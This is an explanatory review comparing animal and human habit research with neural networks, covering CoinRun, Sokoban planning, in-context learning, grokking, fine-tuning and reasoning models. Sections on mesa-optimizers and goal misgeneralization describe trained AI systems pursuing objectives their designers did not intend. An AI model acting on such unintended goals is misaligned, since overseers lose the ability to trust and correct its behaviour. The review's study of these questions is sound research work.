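The gym data also allowed a rough test of sensitivity to reward. When a programme encouraged members to go more often, those whose visits were more predictable responded less. Buyalskaya and colleagues compare this with insensitivity to devaluation, but devaluation makes an outcome less rewarding, whereas the programme made going to the gym more rewarding. People with a settled routine may also have had little room to add visits. The researchers found no evidence of insensitivity to other changes in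 reward that they expected to matter, which they examined before and after people had formed habits. Gym visits had taken six months to become predictable, but they still showed no clear sign of being a habit in the sense used for rats.

### What a change of place does

If a setting triggers a habit, people who move should lose some of their habits. In 2005 Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt studied students who were transferring to a new university. They report that if the move changed where students exercised, those with strong exercise habits kept exercising only if they strongly intended to. If the place was much the same, such as an indoor track at both universities, they kept exercising whatever their intentions. Moving also disrupted television-watching habits if it changed the setting. Changes in setting were unrelated to students' intentions, so a loss of motivation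 doesn't seem to explain the results.

This resembles what happened when experimenters moved habitual rats to another chamber. All the students in the study had moved, so the upheaval of moving can't fully explain the difference between those whose settings stayed similar and those whose settings changed. But a student whose new university has no indoor track has lost a convenient place to run as well as a cue. Buyalskaya and colleagues consider it an open question whether such effects come from missing cues or from changes in costs and opportunities. They mention that turnout fell when Los Angeles County merged polling places, which removed a familiar cue but also made some voters travel further.

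In a laboratory experiment by Lin and colleagues, also described by Wood and colleagues, hungry people learned to choose carrots when an abstract picture appeared, some with extensive training and others with little. They then chose between carrots and M&Ms. The extensively trained people stuck to carrots more often when the picture was on the screen than when it wasn't, while the others tended to choose M&Ms either way. Price and convenience can't explain the picture's effect, because the picture changed neither. It must have influenced the choice more directly, perhaps by triggering a response or by reminding people of what they had been asked to do.

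### The wrong key at the front door

Linnebank and colleagues created a new everyday habit so everyone would start with the same amount of practice. They gave each participant two coloured covers, one for their front-door key and one for a dummy key on the same ring. After three or six weeks, participants swapped the covers, so the colour that had marked the front-door key was now on the dummy key. On the first and last four days of practice, and for four days after the swap, they filled in a short diary each time they came home. They recorded any mistake, how much effort and time they needed to find the right key, and how much attention they had paid to the keys. The main analysis covered 38 people.

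After the swap, people made more mistakes and reported more time and effort than at the end of practice (p = 0.048, 0.006 and 0.002). Six weeks of practice made no detectable difference compared with three. Mistakes and time were not reliably worse than in people's first days with the covers, so most of the decline could have come from people losing what they had gained through practice. Effort rose above its starting level (p = 0.003), which is better evidence that the old colour was interfering.

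The participants also took a laboratory slips-of-action test, in which they had to stop responding to pictures whose outcomes had become worthless. If some people are more prone to habits than others, those who did badly should have had more trouble with their keys. But test scores barely correlated with the combined measure of mistakes, time and effort (r = 0.12). With 38 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a modest link remains possible.

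People who did worse in the laboratory did report a larger increase in attention to their keys after the swap (a correlation of −0.39, p = 0.016). After seeing this result, Linnebank and colleagues suggested that the laboratory test mainly measures the strength of goal-directed control, and that people with weaker control had to concentrate harder on the keys. A more basic difference between the two tests is that the swap changed which response was correct, not the value of an outcome, since everyone still wanted to get through the front door. In time-pressure experiments, these two kinds of change can produce quite different results.

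### Whether a habit still serves a goal

Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argued in 2020 that all human action, including habit, serves some goal. In their example, a professor walks to the usual entrance of an office building despite knowing it is closed for renovation. Most habit researchers would say the familiar route triggered the walk. On Kruglanski and Szumowska's view, as Wood and colleagues present it, a leftover goal of using the old entrance overrode the new goal. Hommel's version, as Melnikoff and colleagues summarise it, requires only a general goal of acting quickly and easily. Practice makes an action quicker and easier, so people with that goal will prefer what they have practised.

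Wood and colleagues object mainly that this view can't be proved wrong, because whenever an experimenter rules out one goal, a critic can propose another. They also cite evidence against some particular goals. In one study, frequent runners recognised the word "running" faster after being subliminally shown the name of a place where they usually ran, but not after being shown their own reasons for running. Occasional runners did recognise it faster after being shown their reasons. This suggests that the place brings running to mind without help from a goal, though it doesn't show that the place makes people go for a run.

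They also reanalysed the three experiments in which De Houwer's group had found that people adjusted flexibly when the points for their responses changed. On the items designed to encourage habit, people were slower to give the new answer. By the model's estimates, the delay was roughly 200 milliseconds at first and had almost vanished after 36 trials. Wood and colleagues think people were holding back an old response. But these items were confusing by design, because a fruit that signalled one key was also the reward for pressing the other. That could have slowed people even without a habit. Everyone had also practised all the items equally, so longer practice can't explain the delay.

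The popcorn experiments are better suited to settling the dispute. De Houwer has suggested that people with strong habits ate stale popcorn because eating popcorn is part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues reply that such people should then have liked the popcorn more, but they didn't. This reply isn't very strong, since someone can value a ritual without enjoying the taste. Neal and colleagues' own data give De Houwer some support. When they asked people to choose between descriptions of eating popcorn, those with stronger habits preferred the more abstract ones, which included "part of the movie experience" (p = 0.036).

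De Houwer's suggestion also explains why the effect disappeared in the meeting room, where there was no film. It explains the second experiment less well, because everyone was at the cinema and only the hand they ate with differed. Someone who eats popcorn to complete the evening has the same reason to eat it with either hand, although the awkwardness might make stale popcorn not worth the effort. That experiment therefore matters most to the dispute, but its key comparison was the one that just missed significance.

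Repeating the popcorn study with several hundred people would help, especially if the experimenters first asked them how much popcorn adds to a film. If the answers accounted for the difference between people with strong and weak habits, the filmgoers would have been pursuing a goal that stale popcorn still served. If they didn't, this goal explanation would have failed a fair test, even if a critic could think of another.

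## Comparing animal habits with trained neural networks

A trained neural network that keeps doing something unrewarded may be acting out of habit or pursuing some other goal, like the filmgoers who ate stale popcorn. A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training with rewards changes the weights so that rewarded outputs become more likely.

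A network trained for a long time in a stable setting may come to act from stored responses, or it may represent an outcome and choose actions that bring it about. To parallel overtraining in animals, a network that acts from stored responses should also have pursued the outcome earlier in its training.

Good performance on a task doesn't show whether a network is goal-directed or acting from habit. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measure how far a language model, a network trained to predict text, uses its abilities on a given task. A score of 0 means the model does no better than random choice, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow. A network with a perfect stored response for every situation could score 1, although by the standards of rat research it would be acting from habit.

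### Matching the terms

| Term in rat research | Closest match in a network | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights | The network need not represent it |
| Outcome | An event in the task, such as reaching a coin | The network may not tell it apart from whatever usually comes with it |
| Training length | Weight updates, attempts at the task or rewards earned | These can vary separately, as sessions, presses and pellets can |
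| Devaluation | Lowering the reward for an outcome, or telling the network that it is worthless | A lower reward changes nothing until the network learns about it |
| Extinction test | A test with fixed weights and no feedback | Fixed weights alone don't prevent learning |

For a rat, a food pellet is both a reinforcer and an outcome. In a neural network, these roles can be completely separate, because the reward can go only to the training algorithm. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) points out that once training ends, a network's actions no longer depend on the objective used to train it.

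Devaluing a reward for a trained network is harder than it sounds. If an experimenter freezes the weights and then sets the reward for a coin to zero, even a perfectly goal-directed network will keep collecting coins, because nothing it can detect has changed. A rat would also keep pressing a lever for pellets if someone spoiled them without letting it taste one.

The network therefore needs a separate phase in which it is exposed to the outcome and learns its new value without making the old response. Rats do this by eating pellets in another cage. But a network usually uses the same weights for many purposes, so learning that coins are worthless could weaken the old response directly. One safeguard would be to train an identical copy of the network in the same way with a different outcome, as Adams and Dickinson did with two foods.

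Freezing the weights makes any test an extinction test in one sense, because the training algorithm can no longer change the network. However, recurrent networks carry information from one step to the next, and *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes some that learn quickly from experience with fixed weights. A language model can also use the results of its earlier actions if they remain in its input. The experimenter must therefore also keep rewards and other feedback out of the input.

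The comparison is weakest where it concerns the brain. Rats have partly separate circuits for goal-directed actions and habits, but a network need not, and the same weights may contribute to both.

### Planning after model-free training

How a network was trained isn't enough to infer how it makes choices. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a recurrent network trained with a model-free method made choices on the two-step task that looked model-based under the usual analysis. The evidence was only behavioural, so the network might have been using a clever rule rather than predicting outcomes.

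Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a neural network's activity. Their agent had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's activity, for each square, whether the agent would later step there and from which direction. Another classifier predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. Both did far better than classifiers given only the board.

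Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the routes became more accurate, as expected if the network was still computing them.

In 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, the researchers then altered the network's activity to represent the agent taking the long path. The agent took that path and solved the level 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30 per cent after random changes of similar size. Changing the planned route of a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of levels, which was still better than random changes.

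Bush and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the network represented future actions and used those representations to act. The evidence that it compared plans by their consequences is weaker, since it rests partly on examples in which the network replaced a poor route with a better one. They also didn't devalue any outcome, and an agent that can plan how to get a box to a target may still be unable to stop when boxes on targets become worthless.

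### Learned optimization

Hubinger and colleagues ask when we should expect training to produce a network that itself searches for good actions. They call a system an optimizer if it searches among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. They use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that is an optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

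Their argument depends on how varied the task is. Suppose a network faces N situations, each needing a different policy. Training supplies a total amount of optimization, P, measured by how many times it can halve the set of possible policies. Building a network that does x units of searching in each situation uses up f(x) of the total, and the remainder goes into stored responses, divided among the N situations. The best x is the one that maximises

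(P − f(x)) / N + x

The figures below use an invented cost, f(x) = 5x².

| Situations (N) | Training (P) | Searching per situation | Stored tuning per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 10 | 15 |

With one situation, searching has no advantage over storing the answer. With 100 situations, searching accounts for two thirds of the work. Doubling the total training, P, then adds no searching, provided P was already large enough to support the best amount, x. This is because x depends only on the number of situations, N, and on how much training searching requires. All the extra training goes into stored tuning, whose share of the work rises from a third to three fifths.

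That looks a little like overtraining, but the network still searches as much as before, so nothing in the model would make the network insensitive to devaluation. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and they offer arguments rather than experiments.

They also argue that pressure for speed favours stored responses. If training penalises slow computation, it is better to work out useful rules in advance than to have the network search each time it acts. Keramati and colleagues make a similar argument in their theory of arbitration by time, which says that rats lose reward while they deliberate. Many networks, however, do the same amount of computation for every action, so they save no time by not searching. The argument applies more clearly to a language model that can write out its reasoning at varying length, if its training favours short answers.

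### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with a new layout in each level. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

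Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal. In a video game, such an agent might have learned to seek the end of the level, or it might have learned to run right and jump over obstacles with no representation of where that leads.

Moving the coin changes where running right leads but not what the coin is worth, so it is closer to changing what a lever does than to a devaluation test. It also doesn't test overtraining, because the researchers varied the coin's position rather than the length of training. An agent that had never learned to seek the coin had no coin-directed control to lose.

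Putting the coin in a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much better at finding it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere. Training with the coin always in the same position was ambiguous, and more of the same training wouldn't resolve that.

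Another experiment tested whether the agent was trying to reach the wall at the end of the level. The network had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward to help train the actor. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest when the agent was just short of the wall. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. It kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. So it wasn't trying to reach the wall, but its goal could still have been to get as far right as possible.

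Langosco and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether an agent's route is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed policy. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it went to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. It gave 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The second case resembles the maze test in which overtrained rats repeated their old turn from a new starting point. But a network could look goal-directed without representing the goal if it stored the correct move towards the old goal from every square. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments.

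Several further experiments could help separate a stored response from a different goal in CoinRun:

| Change at test | Stored response of running right | Goal of reaching the end |
|---|---|---|
| The only route to the end first goes left | Runs right and gets stuck | Takes the detour |
| The end of the level becomes unpleasant in a separate phase | Runs there as before | Avoids it |
| Researchers alter the network's representation of where the end is | No change of destination | Heads for the new place |

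An agent might fail the detour because it had never learned to run left, so researchers would have to check that it could. Passing all three tests would be strong evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal. To attribute a stored response to overtraining, researchers would also need to show that an earlier copy of the same agent had pursued the coin.

Some trained agents seem to have goals their designers didn't intend. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents had coherent preferences among objects they hadn't encountered in training. Values learned in one stage of training also persisted after a second stage that no longer rewarded them. An agent that still approaches an object it learned to value in the first stage may be acting on an out-of-date value instead of a habit, like the rats that had never tasted their drink when they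 weren't thirsty.

### A devaluation experiment for networks

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how to give a network a test closer to the full devaluation test. Schulz and Scheuber want to know whether compulsive behaviour comes from weak goal-directed control or from overly strong habits, but their design would also test for an effect of overtraining.

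Two identical agents learn from reward to make particular responses to particular cues, one with brief training and the other with extended training. The experimenters then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agents that the outcome is now worthless. They test the agents without feedback, and also test whether the agents know which response earns which outcome. Finally, they silence the pathway that links the cue directly to the response and see whether this makes the agents sensitive to devaluation.

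| Explanation of continued responding | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Little difference | Poor | Still insensitive |
| Strong habit | Insensitive only after long training | Intact | Sensitive again |

The knowledge test would identify agents that, like some people in the human experiments, never learned which response earned which outcome. Silencing the pathway corresponds to inactivating a rat's infralimbic cortex and, as in rats, should reduce responding only for the devalued outcome.

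Behaviour alone is weak evidence of habit in a language model, because its training text contains descriptions of habits. A model might keep responding after long practice because agents in those descriptions usually do. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two checks. The first is to ask language models from other developers to predict the results beforehand. If they predict the habit pattern correctly, the result can't distinguish a real habit from a continuation of familiar text. The second is to test a "told copy", which reads an account of the training but doesn't go through it. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, reading a description was enough to produce the behaviour. If it behaves differently, the experimenters still have to show that it can use such descriptions in another task.

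Silencing avoids this problem because the text the model reads stays the same. But it requires a cue-to-response pathway that researchers can separate from the rest of the network, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely have one. A network can also solve the same simple task in many ways, including with a rule that involves neither habits nor predicted outcomes.

### The closest experiments so far

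In November 2026 Schulz and Scheuber wrote that nobody had run their design, and no later study appears to have done so. A few experiments closely resemble parts of it.

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, trained a simulated robot to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, which earned 1,000 points, rather than the right exit, which earned 500. They trained agents for 40,000 to 320,000 steps, then made the left exit worthless. On the first two trials after this change, agents that had trained longer were less likely to switch to the right exit.

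This looks like overtraining in a rat, but the researchers had built the agent with two kinds of control. One proposed an action from what the robot saw, and the other also used an image of a goal. The agent combined them, giving more weight to whichever was less uncertain, which is close to the theory of Daw and colleagues. The researchers also replaced the goal image with one of the right exit, so the agent didn't have to work out where to go instead. Learning continued during the test, although two trials left little time for it. The experiment shows that this design can reproduce the effect, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network would develop it.

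*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) varied training length in a network agent that chose between a "lever press" and "leisure". It then changed the rewards for each action and trained the agent for another 750 trials before measuring its choices. This procedure corresponds to omission and contingency degradation, not devaluation in extinction.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the language-model experiment most similar to the animal studies of overtraining. They trained models mainly to imitate recorded actions in simulated environments, then changed the task so that the recorded next action was wrong. In most settings, versions saved later in training took that action more often. In one case, a model correctly restated its new task of putting two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

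The phone example resembles a habit that persists despite intact knowledge, but being able to repeat an instruction doesn't show that a model knows what its action will produce. The new task also changed which action was correct, like the swapped keys in Hardwick's experiment, but didn't change the value of any earned outcome. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether silencing a pathway would make the models follow the new task. That test would be easier in the robot built by Han and colleagues, whose habitual part is already known, but recovery there would reveal little about networks that weren't designed with two parts.

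## What longer training does to neural networks

Researchers often compare a network early and late in training, though rarely to look for habits. With more training, some networks go from working out answers to recalling them, and others do the reverse. Long training can also make a network harder to train further, and this is easy to mistake for habit.

### From examples in the input to stored answers

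A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can answer a question using examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It can also answer from what training has stored in its weights.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a task that a network could solve in two ways. Each input contained eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, then a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

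The researchers tested whether the network was using the examples by giving it inputs that randomly labelled one character 0 and another 1, so memorised labels were no help. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell as training continued, even though the network kept improving on the training task. An earlier study with the same settings did not capture the decline because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

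In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied how a two-layer transformer shifted from using the examples in its input to relying on memory. The training data had 12,800 characters, and each input included two labelled images. In one test, they swapped the two labels, so a network using the examples would give the swapped label and one relying on memory would give the old label. Early in training, the network mostly gave the swapped label. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training inputs, and by the end the network gave the old label.

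The network still used its input as well as its memory, though. It matched the memorised label to one of the labels in the input and copied it from there. When the right label was missing from the input, it did barely better than chance.

The second layer did the copying under both strategies and changed little. The first layer changed from linking each label to the image before it to processing each label by itself. The shared second layer helps explain why the network temporarily used the examples. When the researchers trained a new network on inputs it could solve only by using the examples, it learned very slowly, but it learned quickly if they gave it the second layer of a fully trained network.

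They summarised the competition in a small model, in which training reduces

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × |a|² × |d|²

E₁ is the error left in the strategy that uses the examples, and E₂ is the error left in the one that uses memorised labels. The vector a stands for the parts of the network that only the first strategy needs, and d for the parts that only the second needs. The parts that both strategies share enter through E₁ and E₂. In the simulation, a had 20 numbers and d had 160, so the network learned to use the examples first. But when μ is above zero, only memory can bring the loss to zero. As d grows, the last term pushes a back towards zero. If μ is zero, both strategies can solve the task perfectly, and the network keeps the one it learns first.

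This suggested that making the examples as useful as memory could prevent the change. To do this, the researchers included the exact image that the network had to label among the examples, not just another drawing of the same character. The network then kept using the examples for as long as they trained it. The table combines this result with those from 2023.

| Change to the training | Effect on the use of examples |
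|---|---|
| More characters to learn | Fades more slowly |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Appears later and fades more slowly |
| Some characters far more common than others | Never appears |
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider layers | Reaches a higher peak and fades more slowly |
| A moderate penalty on large weights | No fading during the runs |
| Exact image among the examples | No fading during the runs |

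These networks moved towards stored responses, and the change could not be seen during training because both strategies gave the same answers. But neither strategy involves wanting an outcome. Swapping the labels changes which answer is correct, as swapping the keys did in Hardwick's experiment, but it does not devalue any outcome.

The networks also seem to have lost more than overtrained rats do. Their accuracy fell even on the 0-and-1 test, where using the examples was the only way to succeed, so they had become less able to use the examples, not just more inclined to rely on memory. Combining an early first layer with the final second layer brought back the use of examples, but it did so by restoring old weights, whereas inactivating a rat's infralimbic cortex restores nothing that the rat had lost.

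Nobody had documented this decline in large language models by 2023. Singh and colleagues suggest that the large number of words in language, most of them rare, may delay it.

### From memorised answers to a general rule

Longer training can also replace memorised answers with a rule. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) describes this change, called grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. A network first gets its training examples right while doing badly on new ones. It gets the new ones right only after much more training.

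Many of the experiments use clock arithmetic. On a seven-hour clock, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2. A network trains on some of the possible sums and is tested on the rest. It can't have memorised the answers to sums it has never seen, so getting them right suggests it has learned a rule.

Longer training doesn't guarantee that a network will move from memorising to generalising. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between the two, with the result depending on the network's size. In tests on clock arithmetic, the range of sizes that reliably showed a delay between memorising and generalising narrowed as the clocks got bigger. For clocks of 193, 197 and 199 hours, no size tested showed the delay in all ten runs. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a network reached about 98 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of addition and subtraction but stayed at zero on problems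 held out of training, however long it trained.

Unlike the small networks in these experiments, most language models see each piece of training text only about once (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, 2025), so they aren't memorising a small set of examples through repetition.

Singh and colleagues call the loss of in-context learning the opposite of grokking, because the network ends up with the less general solution. A penalty on large weights can encourage grokking, and it kept their networks using the examples, so it seems to favour the more general solution in both cases. They infer that using the examples requires smaller weights than memorising the labels. If so, the network moves towards whichever solution the training procedure favours in the long run, and longer training only gives it time to get there.

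Grokking is evidence that long training doesn't always produce a store of separate answers. But it doesn't make a network goal-directed, because a network that has learned the rule for adding hours still goes straight from question to answer without predicting the answer's consequences.

### Planning that develops during training

Sokoban resembles lever pressing more than clock arithmetic does, because the agent can predict the consequences of its moves. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They tested each copy on 1,000 levels, with and without making it wait five steps at the start. Waiting helped most in the copies whose activity best predicted the agent's later moves. Rewarding the agent without giving it a model of the game therefore made it plan more, at least at first.

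In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) followed a similar agent for longer. Waiting six steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. Most of this benefit appeared by 70 million training steps, and it grew slightly until 200 million. After that, the benefit held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones.

The late decline on medium levels could mean that the agent was starting to rely on stored responses. Rats, too, spend less time looking back and forth at a junction after long training. But the agent had also learned to pause on its own. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty, and its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Forced waiting removed about three quarters of the early circles, which suggests that the circles also gave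 the agent time to plan. An agent that already pauses when it needs to will gain less from forced waiting, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect something like this happened on medium levels. The agent may also have had fewer unsolved levels left to improve on.

Altering the plans of early and late copies, as Bush and colleagues did with a single agent, would help decide between these explanations. If altering the plans did not change how late copies acted on medium levels, those copies would probably be using stored responses there.

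Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that some of the agent's weights encode how each move changes a position in the game. These weights extend a possible route square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If the route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and lets another route replace it. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when the researchers made these weights 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

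This is much like knowing what a lever does. But in the 2024 study, the researchers looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one, though they had little confidence that none existed. The agent meets the belief condition used for rats more clearly than the desire condition.

### Networks that become harder to teach

Language models are usually pretrained to predict a huge amount of text, then fine-tuned for a purpose such as following instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of a model with a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. The model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). After fine-tuning, though, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3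 trillion, and about as well as a copy with half its pretraining. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, the researchers trained much smaller models and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. Suppose extra pretraining cuts a model's error from 10 to 9 but raises the error that fine-tuning adds from 1 to 3. The model's error after fine-tuning then rises from 11 to 12.

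These models were harder to fine-tune because they were unusually easy to disturb, not because they resisted change. Fine-tuning destroyed more of what they had already learned. Springer and colleagues could reduce the damage by making smaller changes to the weights, but the models then learned less of the new task.

Other networks do become slower to learn, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reviews evidence that networks trained for a long time on changing tasks get worse at learning new ones. The loss is greatest when the correct answer to the same input keeps changing. Rats, by contrast, tend to form habits when a task stays the same.

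Schulz's own experiment shows that control over rewards matters as well as the amount of training. Two copies of a language model played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A. The other was yoked to it and got the same rewards whatever it chose. When both then learned a new task, the copy that had controlled its rewards improved faster in all eight pairs. Its expected reward per game rose by 0.04 more on average, where a full reward was 1. In a second experiment, both copies trained on identical answers and received equally many rewards, and the copy whose rewards depended on the answers again learned faster. Copies that got no rewards learned about as fast as the yoked ones, so the difference arose mostly because control helped later learning, not because lacking it did harm.

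Slow learning and habit are different problems, and a subject can have either without the other. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does while its abilities are intact. Loss of plasticity is the loss of an ability, while a devaluation test measures a disposition, because it checks whether a subject acts on something it has already learned. Adams's overtrained rats were insensitive to devaluation but could still learn once the lever earned pellets again. A language model that had become slow to learn might still stop collecting coins when its instructions described them as worthless, since reading an instruction doesn't require any change to its weights.

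If the devaluation itself requires training, however, a slow learner can look habitual simply because it hasn't yet learned the new value.

### Reasoning models and familiar problems

Reasoning models are language models trained, often with rewards for correct answers, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave such models 164 problems that looked like well-known ones but had a changed condition. One problem was Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, except that the rabbits were permanently infertile. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and gave the usual Fibonacci answer.

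The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the altered puzzles. It counts only attempts in which the model's reasoning included the changed condition, so simple misreading shouldn't explain the errors.

| Models compared | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 69 |
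| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 66 |

This looks like a habit that survives despite intact knowledge, but it isn't clear that longer training caused it. Every row except DeepSeek's compares one model with its long reasoning switched on and off, so longer training can't explain the difference in those rows. DeepSeek's R1 did have extra training, but this also taught it a different way of answering. Jang and colleagues say they don't know which part of the training is responsible.

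People fall back on old responses when they have to hurry, but time had the opposite effect on Qwen3-32B. When the researchers cut the model's reasoning short, its score on altered competition problems rose from 33 to 54 per cent, while its score on the original problems fell from 75 to 31 per cent. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to drift towards the familiar solution, though the altered problems may also have needed less reasoning.

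*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports a result that looks more like a cue triggering a response. In models that had learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning, the choice of strategy depended more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem. On arithmetic with altered rules, the models usually worked straight through without checking. Making them begin with "Okay" led them to go back over their work and improved their performance by up to 60 per cent, so they could evidently use the better strategy but didn't by default. These comparisons didn't vary the length of training either. Liu and colleagues' experiment did, and later versions of their model more often took an action that a changed task had made wrong.

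General scores for goal-directedness don't fill this gap. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested didn't fully use their abilities. Many could estimate the height of a block well when that was their only task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower. This might reflect trouble combining several steps rather than habit, and the researchers didn't compare versions with different amounts of training. They also counted how many times a model chose to measure a block, as a sign of persistence, but they warn that this can't separate deliberate from habitual behaviour, because a language model can get stuck repeating its own output.

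### Varied training data

Rats seem less likely to form a habit when a signal leads to food only some of the time. Varied training data might protect networks in a similar way, by making stored answers less useful. This is an inference, because the experiments behind it didn't devalue an outcome.

The Sokoban agents trained on 900,000 different levels, so many that memorizing a solution to each would have been of little use, and they learned to plan. Experiments on in-context learning suggest that the kind of variety matters. Singh and colleagues compared two sets of 256,000 images, one with 20 images of each of 12,800 characters and the other with 160 images of each of 1,600 characters. Networks trained on more characters used the examples in their input more and kept doing so for longer, perhaps because they had less practice with each label. In the 2025 study, removing a source of variety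 helped, because the network kept using the examples when they included the exact image it had to label. Variety itself may matter less than whether a network's current input is a better guide than its memory.

Unreliable guidance is a closer parallel to unpredictable food. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), language models received written problem-solving procedures, some of them misleading. A bad procedure lowered a model's score on competition mathematics by 20 points before training on examples that included misleading procedures, and by 6.7 points afterward. After this training, the model also relied less on good procedures, but further training that rewarded correct results restored some of that reliance. Training of this kind also made models better at adapting when the guidance became more or less reliable. However, following a procedure in the input differs from repeating an old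 response, and the experiment compared kinds of training rather than lengths of training.

To test directly whether variety prevents habits, researchers could train some agents on a few situations and others on many, for equally long, and then devalue an outcome. The value of every outcome should stay the same until then. Otherwise, the agents could learn to track changing values as part of the task and pass the test whether or not variety prevents habits.
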